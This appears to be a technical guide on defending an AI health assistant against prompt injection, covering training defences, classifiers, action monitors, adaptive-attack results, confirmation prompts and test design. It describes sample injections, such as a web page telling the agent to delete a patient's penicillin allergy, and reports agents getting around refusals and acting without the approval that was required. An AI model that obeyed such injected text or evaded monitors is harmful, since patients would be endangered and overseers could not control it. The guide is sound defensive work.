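Limits on access leave two gaps. A page can still give the assistant false information about warfarin, and a developer who keeps the write tool still relies on the model to use it properly. Developers try to close both gaps by training the model to ignore instructions found in web pages and by adding software that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

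| Defence | Where it acts | How it could stop the deleted allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | In the model's training | The model learns that a web page has no authority to give orders |
| Preference training | In the model's training | The model learns to favour answers that ignore injected instructions |
| Spotlighting | As the page enters the context | Software marks the page's text as a stranger's |
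| Page classifier | Before the page enters the context | A separate model flags the page, and software withholds it |
| Action monitor | Between the tool call and the record server | A second model compares the deletion with the patient's request |

### Training the model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context by who wrote them, with the developer's instructions first, the user's request second, and tool results such as web pages last. They used conversations in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction that conflicted with higher-ranked text, and trained a model to answer as if that instruction weren't there.

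The example assistant may accept requests to change the record from the patient but not from a web page. This rule is hard to apply because legitimate medical pages contain many instructions, such as "stop taking the antibiotic if you get a rash" or "tell your doctor if you take warfarin." The model has to pass these on as information without carrying them out itself.

SecAlign, a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta, trains the model on pairs of answers. Each training example has a context *x* that contains an injected instruction, a good answer *y*⁺ that does only what the user asked, and a bad answer *y*⁻ that follows the injection. For the antibiotic task, *y*⁺ could be a summary of the interaction with warfarin and *y*⁻ a call to delete the allergy. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

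loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad answer less likely, than in the frozen copy. A program can produce the pairs by inserting injections into ordinary tasks.

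Training makes *p*(*y*⁻|*x*) very small, but not zero, for injections like the ones in the examples. The formula doesn't constrain this probability for text unlike any of them.

Developers therefore keep generating new attacks to train on. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections, according to the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also used this kind of training on the agent in its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas. It released a retrained model in December 2025 after internal tests uncovered a new class of attack, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports.

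### Marking the page's text

Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting in 2024, which changes a page's text before software adds it to the context so that the model can tell it apart from the rest. The software can put markers around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the text in a form the model can decode. The developer's instructions explain that text in this form is only data. Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened developer instructions and a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

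Inserting a character between every two words of the antibiotic page marks its text, so an instruction halfway down no longer looks like something the patient typed. A small developer can add this in an afternoon, without retraining the model. However, the model may still follow a marked instruction.

### Screening the page

A classifier is a model that sorts input into categories, here pages with an injection and pages without one. If it flags a page, ordinary software can withhold the page, cut the suspicious passage or end the task.

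Because injections are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages (both figures are invented). In their crawl, Khodayari and Acharya found injections on about 8 pages per million. At that rate, for every million pages, the classifier would flag about 7 with injections and 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real. A patient who saw every alarm would soon ignore them. It would be better for the assistant to skip flagged pages without alerting the patient and use the next search result, at least for a common drug with plenty of good sources.

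A classifier that looks for orders will also miss plain falsehoods, such as the made-up claims in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues.

### Comparing the action with the request

An action monitor receives the user's request and the tool call that the model proposes, and checks whether the call serves the request. It should catch the deleted allergy easily, because the patient asked only about their medication list. An added supplement is harder to catch, because the patient wanted to add a medicine. The right antibiotic at the wrong dose would be hardest to catch, because the call would match the request.

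The developer has to decide whether the monitor reads the web page. If it does, the injected instruction can influence the monitor as well as the agent, but a monitor that hasn't read the page may block a reasonable step that the page made necessary, such as looking up a second medicine.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests MELON, a research system that runs the agent twice. MELON first runs the agent normally and records the tool calls. For the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results from the first. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the instruction behind it probably came from the page.

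OpenAI's Auto-review monitor uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside a fixed sandbox. When it blocks one, it sends the agent a message to avoid similar actions. OpenAI tested it on dots, the always-on assistants it is connecting to health data, by editing real employee sessions so that an action in each was no longer allowed. The company made 30 cases in each of six categories, many of them deliberately borderline. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Patients often make requests with this ambiguity. For example, "update my medication list" leaves it unclear whether the assistant may mark an old medicine as stopped.

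An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests at Astra's launch, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. The developer of the example assistant can avoid relying on the agent's cooperation by sending every record request through software that enforces the monitor's decision.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

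A defence that works well against attacks its designers know about can still do badly against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

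The results include several of the methods described above:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
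| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and Meta SecAlign reported that 2% succeeded. Those results alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

These figures are close to the worst case. The attackers had ample computing power and, for the classifiers, could see the detector's confidence score. Someone attacking the example assistant would get less feedback, but could open an account and test pages on their own copy until one worked. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

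Nasr and colleagues still call classifiers "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy". Most injections that surveys have found on the web are crude, so a simple filter would stop some real attacks.

Adding more layers helps less than it would if they failed independently. If a classifier, the model and a monitor each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. But an instruction that resembles routine clinical housekeeping may get past all three for the same reason, and Nasr and colleagues got past several classifiers used together.

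A vendor's low attack success rate therefore means little unless the vendor also states whether the attackers knew the defence, how many attempts they had and whether they could adjust between attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that even then a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Figures for current models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its coding and computer-use agent tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, so builders should read the details before upgrading.

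That comparison is relative, and the rates for Opus 5 help interpret it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those rates, drawing on Anthropic's system card for the model. The figures for Astra and dots come from OpenAI.

| Model and test | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's test | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |
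| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | General injection test | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | Third-party content read by agents | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Dots, GPT-Red | Malicious emails, refined after each failure | 2,638 in total | Confirmation policy on | 0% |

Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 attacks from public competitions to build its benchmark for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 27.0% on the same benchmark. Opus 5 looks safer than Astra in the table, but the two Gray Swan tests may have used different attacks and safeguards, so their results aren't directly comparable.

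On OpenAI's internal GPT-Red test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same figure for Sol. Astra was also trained against GPT-Red, so its result may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks. Gray Swan's outside attacks are a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar ones, although nobody adapted them to Astra.

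#### What the number of attempts means

The 0.21% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas the 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real attempts succeed less often than this formula predicts. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The difference is probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

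An attacker with a public page gets one attempt for every assistant that opens it. If 1,000 patients' assistants opened the antibiotic page and each had a 0.21% chance of following the injected instructions, about two would. But they would all read the same text, so a page that worked on one would probably work on many, and the attacker could test this before publishing.

If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a score of zero would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3% (95% confidence). Attackers don't pick their methods at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

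#### What the safeguards add

In older figures, Anthropic separates the effect of the model's training from that of the safeguards around it. The figures give the share of all attacks that succeeded in a browser test where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
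| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |

The first set of safeguards made little difference, but the improved set prevented at least 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. A developer who builds a health assistant on one of these models can't assume the model comes with the safeguards from the vendor's own browser product.

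The setting in which a model works can affect its resistance to prompt injection more than safeguards do. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates are out of date for current models, but they show why a good score in coding is not evidence that an agent can safely operate a patient portal.

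#### Gaps in the published tests

Developers run different prompt injection tests. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, while OpenAI reported one test of known attacks on its connectors. Google published no injection test for Gemini, and Meta published a single score on the AgentDojo benchmark. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models scored nearly perfectly on it.

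The tests of dots are the most relevant to an assistant that works unattended. Besides the refined emails in the table, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response. It says the remaining known attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. Emails differ from web pages, though, and the results don't cover changes to health records.

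Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, more often produced output suggesting they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that recognises a test might resist an injection there but follow a similar one on an ordinary page.

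### A guarded workflow in healthcare

*Why Trust Your Agent?*, by Liam Kearns of the software company AuraQ, measures the combined effect of several defences in a medical application. The application writes reports on hospital visits, including a Covid-19 assessment for some patients. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled the model's prompt on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter it. All requests also shared one conversation, so an attack in one request could bring up another patient's report.

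Kearns divided the work among four agents that choose the steps, find the patient's data, compare X-rays and write the report. The server now assembled the text, each agent started afresh for every request, and software blocked any tool that wasn't on that agent's list. Another check looked for unauthorised tool calls before the software released an agent's output. A filter also gave each incoming report request a risk score:

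risk = min(1, 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords)

"Similarity" measures how closely the text resembles any of 55 injection phrases, "anomaly" measures how much it differs from ordinary requests, and "keywords" adds up to 0.6 for suspicious terms. The filter rejected requests that scored 0.70 or more. It logged those between 0.40 and 0.70 but let them through.

Kearns ran 500 attack trials with synthetic patient records on five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini:

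| Where the attacker put the text | Success in the original design | Success in the new design |
|---|---|---|
| A stored X-ray record that the agent retrieves | 31% | 10% |
| A free-text field in the patient's hospital record | 42% | 25% |
| The request itself, altered by a logged-in user | 59% | Not tested, as the new design removes this route |

The share of accurate reports also rose, from 72.5% to 86.5%. Reports took longer with all five models, and the cost per report rose by up to 20% for four of them. With the fifth, GPT-4.1-nano, Covid-19 reports cost 51% more.

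The filter stopped the attack in at most six of the 43 trials in which an attack worked on the old design and failed on the new one. The tool lists stopped it in another six, and each time the model attempted the forbidden call before software blocked it. Kearns couldn't attribute the other 31 failures to a particular control.

Most of the attacks that still worked were medically dangerous. Of 35 successes against the new design, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. The success rate of attacks with other aims, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. But when the attacker used a free-text field to change the diagnosis, the rate fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%. The agent that stated the diagnosis needed no extra tool or data to state a false one. A health assistant allowed to give advice on antibiotics has the same weakness.

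Kearns suggests that software should copy clinical values from trusted tools into the report after the model has finished writing, so that injected text can't change them. He hasn't tested this. In the example assistant, the developer could display the official interaction warning for warfarin beside the model's answer, whatever the model wrote.

The size of the improvement depends on an unusually weak baseline, since a well-built single agent would not have shared conversations between patients. Kearns ran each attack only once per model and design, and he scored every result himself, knowing which design had produced it. He grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results. He also tested no adaptive attacks and no attacks delivered through web pages, so the attack success rates for the new design are probably lower than an attacker who studies the filter would achieve.

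### Whether training can ever be enough

In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely. Programmers defeated SQL injection, an attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately. The centre doubts that a similar fix will work for prompt injection because a language model does not distinguish internally between the two and only predicts the next token. It advises developers to limit the damage through the design of the system.

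The companies that train the models largely accept this. OpenAI admitted in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. Anthropic reduced its browser agent's rate to about 1% but still considered that a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control and tells developers to restrict network access to the destinations an agent needs.

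Both companies nonetheless keep investing in training, and their results give them reason to continue. OpenAI calls Astra "our most robust model to prompt injection to date", and the fall from 3.77% to 0.21% took one generation of models. If the rate keeps falling, injections could become less dangerous to patients than the model's ordinary mistakes.

Falling attack success rates are not conclusive because, as Nasr and colleagues explain, training against a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed against new ones, first in image recognition and now in language models. In image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks throughout, and then only against the types of attack it covered. Training against GPT-Red appears to follow this approach, so the earlier failures are not direct evidence against it. It is still uncertain whether an automated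 attacker can cover the range of attacks people think of. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Much of the disagreement is about how much protection is enough. Even if attacks succeed only 0.21% of the time on average, a determined attacker can still find a page that works nearly every time. In the penicillin allergy example, the developer can limit what the access token permits without waiting for this disagreement to be resolved.

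Bad advice is different because the assistant can't do its job without giving advice. Unless the developer limits it to vetted sources, the patient depends on the model's judgement of what it reads. The published tests provide little evidence about that judgement. Gray Swan's benchmark for Astra counts harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data, but not false statements such as a claim that an antibiotic is safe with warfarin.

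## Asking the patient or clinician to confirm a change

If the model follows the injected instruction and the token permits deletion, the developer's software can still hold the request and ask a person about it before the record server receives it. The chance of losing the penicillin allergy then depends on that person too:

P(deletion) = P(the request reaches the approval step) × P(the person approves it)

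A confirmation step helps only if the second factor is well below 1. In the experiments and hospital records below, it is often close to 1, especially when confirmation prompts are frequent and include little explanation.

### Which actions need confirmation

If the software asked the patient to confirm every tool call in the antibiotic task, they would get at least five requests, and only the last would concern a change. The patient also couldn't judge the requests to open web pages, because a page's address doesn't show whether the page contains an injected instruction.

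It is better for the agent to ask for confirmation only when an action would change the record or send a message, and when the patient can tell whether they wanted the action.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | No request | The patient agreed to this when connecting the record |
| Searching or opening a page | No request, but software checks the address for private data | The patient can't judge a page before it opens |
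| Adding a medicine | Confirmation | The patient knows what they were prescribed |
| Changing or stopping a medicine | Confirmation, then review by a clinician | A mistake with warfarin could be fatal |
| Deleting an allergy or marking it inactive | Review by a second person | A mistake is hard to notice and could be fatal |
| Messaging the care team | Confirmation showing the recipient and full text | A doctor may act on the message |
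| Messaging anyone else | Blocked | The task never requires it |
| Cancelling an appointment | Confirmation showing the date and purpose | The patient knows whether they still want the visit |

Under these rules, the antibiotic task normally produces one request.

### How people respond to frequent requests

The largest published figures for an AI agent come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

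Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it changed the command in one permission request to a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a patient would be with their own record. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated reviewer.

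Many users turn off confirmation requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the confirmation request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Clinicians have had the same problem with prescribing software for decades. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes "alert fatigue", in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more often they see it. The effect can spread to other types of alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in one set of hospital data from 2023. The rate was almost the same for penicillin alerts (98.7%) and for alerts about life-threatening reactions (98.5%).

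Many of these overrides are sound. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that between 63.4% and 100% of allergy overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. But when most alerts are unnecessary, prescribers are likely to dismiss the necessary ones too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medicines. Reviewers judged allergy alerts to be among those most often wrongly overridden.

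People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, though they may be objecting to the approach rather than a danger. The timing of requests also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred a few checks during a task to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.54% faster with the checks during the task.

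Before opening any web page, the example assistant could therefore ask the patient to approve a short plan: read the allergies and medicines, look up the antibiotic, and add it to the medicine list. Software would refuse any other change during that task, as in the plan-then-execute pattern.

### What the request should show

A request can look harmless by itself and still break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

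Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe approval requests from office tasks. The approval request had four versions, and 20 volunteers saw each one.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
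| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating it made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests in each of the last two versions.

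Half of the requests the volunteers saw were also unsafe. A patient might approve hundreds of safe changes before an unsafe one appears, and would probably be less alert by then. These rates can therefore help in designing a request, but not in predicting how often patients would approve the deletion.

For the deleted allergy, a poor request and a good one might look like this:

| Part | Poor request | Good request |
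|---|---|---|
| Question | "Allow the assistant to update your health record?" | "Remove penicillin from your allergy list?" |
| What the patient asked for | Not shown | "Check online whether this antibiotic is safe for me and update my medication list" |
| Change | "Tidying up outdated entries" | Before: penicillin allergy, active, confirmed by a clinician. After: no entry |
| Source | Not shown | The address of the page that the assistant opened before requesting the change |
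| Consequence | Not shown | "Prescribing software may stop warning doctors about penicillin" |
| Buttons | "Allow", "Always allow", "Deny" | "Keep the allergy", "Ask my clinic to review this" |

The patient has just asked for an update, so the poor request looks like part of that update. The good request shows the patient's own words next to a change they never mentioned, and it has no button that immediately deletes the allergy entry.

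Even a good request for confirmation has to interrupt the patient. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks with a compromised agent, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases when a warning appeared once at the start, 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside every answer, and 25.0% when an alert stopped the work because the output looked suspicious. In the medical task, where a tampered questionnaire skewed the agent's report, they noticed only 7.3% of attacks, although they rated that task's risks as the most severe.

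### Building the request from the tool call

The model must not write the request, because a hijacked model can describe the deletion as tidying up. The developer's software already has the pending tool call, which contains the action, the type of entry and its identifier. It can build the request in four steps:

1. It fetches the current entry from the record server, which gives the "before" line.
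2. It applies the pending change to a copy, which gives the "after" line.
3. It looks up the consequence in a table that the developer has prepared with clinicians, for example one sentence for deleting any allergy.
4. It copies the patient's original words and the addresses of the pages opened during the task from its own log.

The last step is less precise than it sounds. Hossain and colleagues track sources with a cautious rule, under which anything new inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

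sources(new value) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

An ordinary agent generates every tool call from its whole context, so the software has to list every page the agent has read in the confirmation request. A system that labels data by source, such as CaMeL, can identify the page that a particular dose came from. If the software can't establish the source, it should mark the source as unknown in the request instead of leaving it blank.

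Approval should cover only the exact request the patient saw. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. To prevent this, the software stores the approved request and sends that copy. If the model changes any input, the software asks for approval again.

The proposed change can also carry text from a web page into the confirmation request, for instance in a free-text note attached to a medicine. An attacker could use that note to urge the patient to approve the change. Strict formats for names and doses leave little room for such text.

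### Alternatives to immediate approval

The assistant can save its changes as **drafts**, which stay out of the active record until someone accepts them. FHIR has a "draft" status for prescriptions, but a developer can also keep drafts in the app's own database, where an injected change can't reach the provider's record. The patient can check the new entry later against the box from the pharmacy. Until they do, the list is out of date, and another doctor might not know that someone on warfarin is also taking the antibiotic, so the app should send a reminder within a day or so. It should never accept a draft just because the patient hasn't responded.

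Marking an entry as patient-reported avoids that delay. The antibiotic appears in the record at once, with a label showing that no clinician has confirmed it. Software can also do this instead of deleting an entry. If the patient says they are no longer allergic to penicillin, the software adds that report beside the allergy and leaves the allergy active, so the prescribing warnings continue. However, unreviewed entries pile up, and a busy doctor may overlook the label and assume a false medicine entry is correct.

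For deletions, the developer can require approval from a second person, preferably a pharmacist or clinician who can look at the history of the allergy. If two reviewers each approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, as the volunteers did with the best design, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 6%. But two people who read the same misleading request will tend to make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should also speak to the patient or check the original notes. A relative would be quicker to reach, but for some patients the relative is the likely attacker. During the wait, a patient whose allergy entry is wrong may get a second-choice antibiotic.

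**Fixed rules** don't depend on anyone's attention. For the example assistant, two would cover the worst cases:

- Reject a new medicine if it belongs to a drug class to which the patient has an active allergy.
- Reject any request from the assistant to delete an allergy or mark it inactive.

The first rule is weak without the second, because an attacker could have the assistant delete the penicillin allergy and then add a penicillin, and the software would find no conflict. The software should therefore compare new medicines with the allergy list as it stood when the task began. The first rule also needs a reliable list of drugs by class, since "amoxicillin" has to match an allergy recorded as "penicillin".

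Hospitals usually let prescribers override such conflicts because many overrides are appropriate, and blocking doctors outright would stop sound treatment. Blocking a patient's assistant does much less harm, because the patient can call the clinic and a doctor can still prescribe the drug.

Automatic blocking has some experimental support. Hossain and colleagues tested two small open models on office tasks with injected instructions, using software that blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. With one model, blocking cut the number of runs in which an unsafe action went through from 52 to 6 out of 120. Completed safe tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120 (83.3%). When the software had incomplete information about the agent's earlier steps, however, blocking every uncertain case reduced completion to 76.7%.

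### What patients and clinicians can judge

Patients can't assess many of the clinical changes they might be asked to confirm. Most can't say whether a new antibiotic requires an earlier INR test, for example, and asking them to approve a request about it would only shift the responsibility onto them.

Patients know things the software doesn't, such as whether they asked for a change, which tablets they take and whether a doctor has ever told them that they are no longer allergic. This makes it easy for them to judge a request to remove the penicillin allergy, but a request to set an entry's "clinical status" to "inactive" is harder to judge, though it could have the same effect. Confirmation therefore works best when it asks about the patient's intentions and experience, and leaves clinical questions to a clinician. It works badly for patients who are very ill, confused or unable to read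 the language of the app, so an app for them should hold more changes for review.

Clinicians know enough to judge a proposed change but have little time to do it. Suppose a practice has 2,000 patients whose assistants each propose one change a month. With 20 working days in a month, that is 100 changes a day. At 33.2 seconds each, the median for the best design in the office study, reviewing them would take about 55 minutes a day. If only one change in 20 needed a clinician's review, such as a deletion or a change to warfarin, there would be five to review each day, taking less than three minutes in total.

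Both figures are optimistic, because checking an old allergy properly takes longer than half a minute. Even on these figures, a practice can't review everything. If it tried, clinicians would probably approve items as automatically as they now override alerts. Patients can confirm routine additions, and fixed rules can remove clear conflicts before anyone reviews them.

### How current products ask for confirmation

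Makers of browser agents and connected assistants use different triggers, and their guides rarely mention health records specifically.

ChatGPT allows low-risk actions by default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists creating, editing or deleting a record and sharing health information among the actions that may need more review. ChatGPT may then ask for approval or refuse. Its approval card describes the app and the proposed action, but the guide does not mention a comparison of old and new values. When ChatGPT changes its own health profile, it shows a confirmation afterward, which the user can use to correct a mistake but not to prevent one.

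Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent, in which Claude asks before each action, lets an automated check decide, or skips approvals. The automated check is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website, which should cover typing a new medicine into a patient portal. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions includes permanent deletions, but its examples are emails, files and messages, so it is unclear whether deleting an allergy entry counts. The list also includes following instructions from web content, which is what a successful injection makes the model do.

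Google's browser agent aims to ask for confirmation before it modifies data, submits a form or schedules an event, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. It also aims to ask before opening sites with highly sensitive health data. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google says the agent checks sites against a fixed list, while before a consequential action it "will try to pause". If the patient portal is on the list, the patient will reliably get a request before the agent opens it. A second request, before the agent deletes an allergy there, depends more on the model.

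Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a broader rule for Work, its agent for connected tools. Work asks for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something. That would cover every change to a record, but the patient or clinician would get more frequent requests.

The settings don't always work as their names suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode at the time had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail through its ordinary connection.

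Anthropic moved further from asking users in October 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In its coding experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But an allergy deletion presented as routine housekeeping could be harder to detect than a dangerous computer command. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

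## Testing the agent and reading the results

A developer who has limited the access token's permissions, chosen a resistant model and designed good confirmation requests still doesn't know how well these defenses work together. To find out, the developer has to attack the finished assistant in a safe copy of its environment and then check what happened to the health record. Published benchmarks can't replace this test because they measure other agents with other tools. But they offer test designs worth copying, and their results show how easy it is to misread a success rate.

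### Setting up the test

The test needs its own record server, filled with invented patients and disconnected from any real server. One patient can be the one with the warfarin prescription and the penicillin allergy. Others should have long, untidy records, since an agent that handles four entries well may do worse with four hundred. The assistant's token should have the same scopes as in the real product, so that the test doesn't allow attacks that are impossible in practice or miss ones that are possible. Messages go to a test inbox, and web requests go to saved pages on the developer's own machines, which log every address the assistant tries to open.

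Software has to restore the test environment to the same starting state after each run. Otherwise, an allergy the assistant deletes in one run will still be missing in the next. For this reason, *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) tested web agents on The Zoo, a set of simulated websites that resets to a fixed state and exposes the data behind each site.

The developer then writes ordinary requests, such as checking the antibiotic, explaining the latest INR or moving an appointment. Only some should require a change to the record. At least one should be a genuine request to remove an allergy after a negative test, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score. If the product sends such requests to the clinic, the correct result is a referral.

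For each task, the developer saves the pages that the assistant would normally open and marks one place on each where an outsider could write, such as a comment, a review or an advert. That place holds an injected instruction in an attacked run and harmless text of about the same length in a clean run, while the rest of the page stays the same. The assistant should open the page with its usual browsing tool, because the tool may remove the instruction when it converts the page. The log should record whether the instruction reached the model's context, since a run in which it didn't is evidence about the browsing tool but not about the model.

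Each harm also needs a target, meaning one specific outcome that software or a person can check:

| Harm | Target in the test | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted allergy | The penicillin entry is missing or inactive | Compare the allergy entries before and after |
| False entry | An invented supplement is on the medication list, or the warfarin is marked as stopped | Compare the prescriptions before and after |
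| Cancelled appointment | The INR visit has the status "cancelled" | Read the appointment's status |
| Leak | A made-up reference number from the record has left the system | Search the web log and test inbox, including for encoded forms |
| False message | The clinic's test inbox holds a report that the patient stopped warfarin | Read the inbox |
| Planted memory | A false note is in the assistant's memory | Inspect the memory, then start a new conversation |
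| Dangerous advice | The answer describes the antibiotic as safe with warfarin | Have a clinician apply written criteria |

Checking only for the target would miss other damage. An agent might misread the injected instruction and deactivate a latex allergy instead of the penicillin one. The software should therefore compare the whole record before and after the run and subtract the changes that the task allows:

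unauthorised changes = all changes found − changes the task allows

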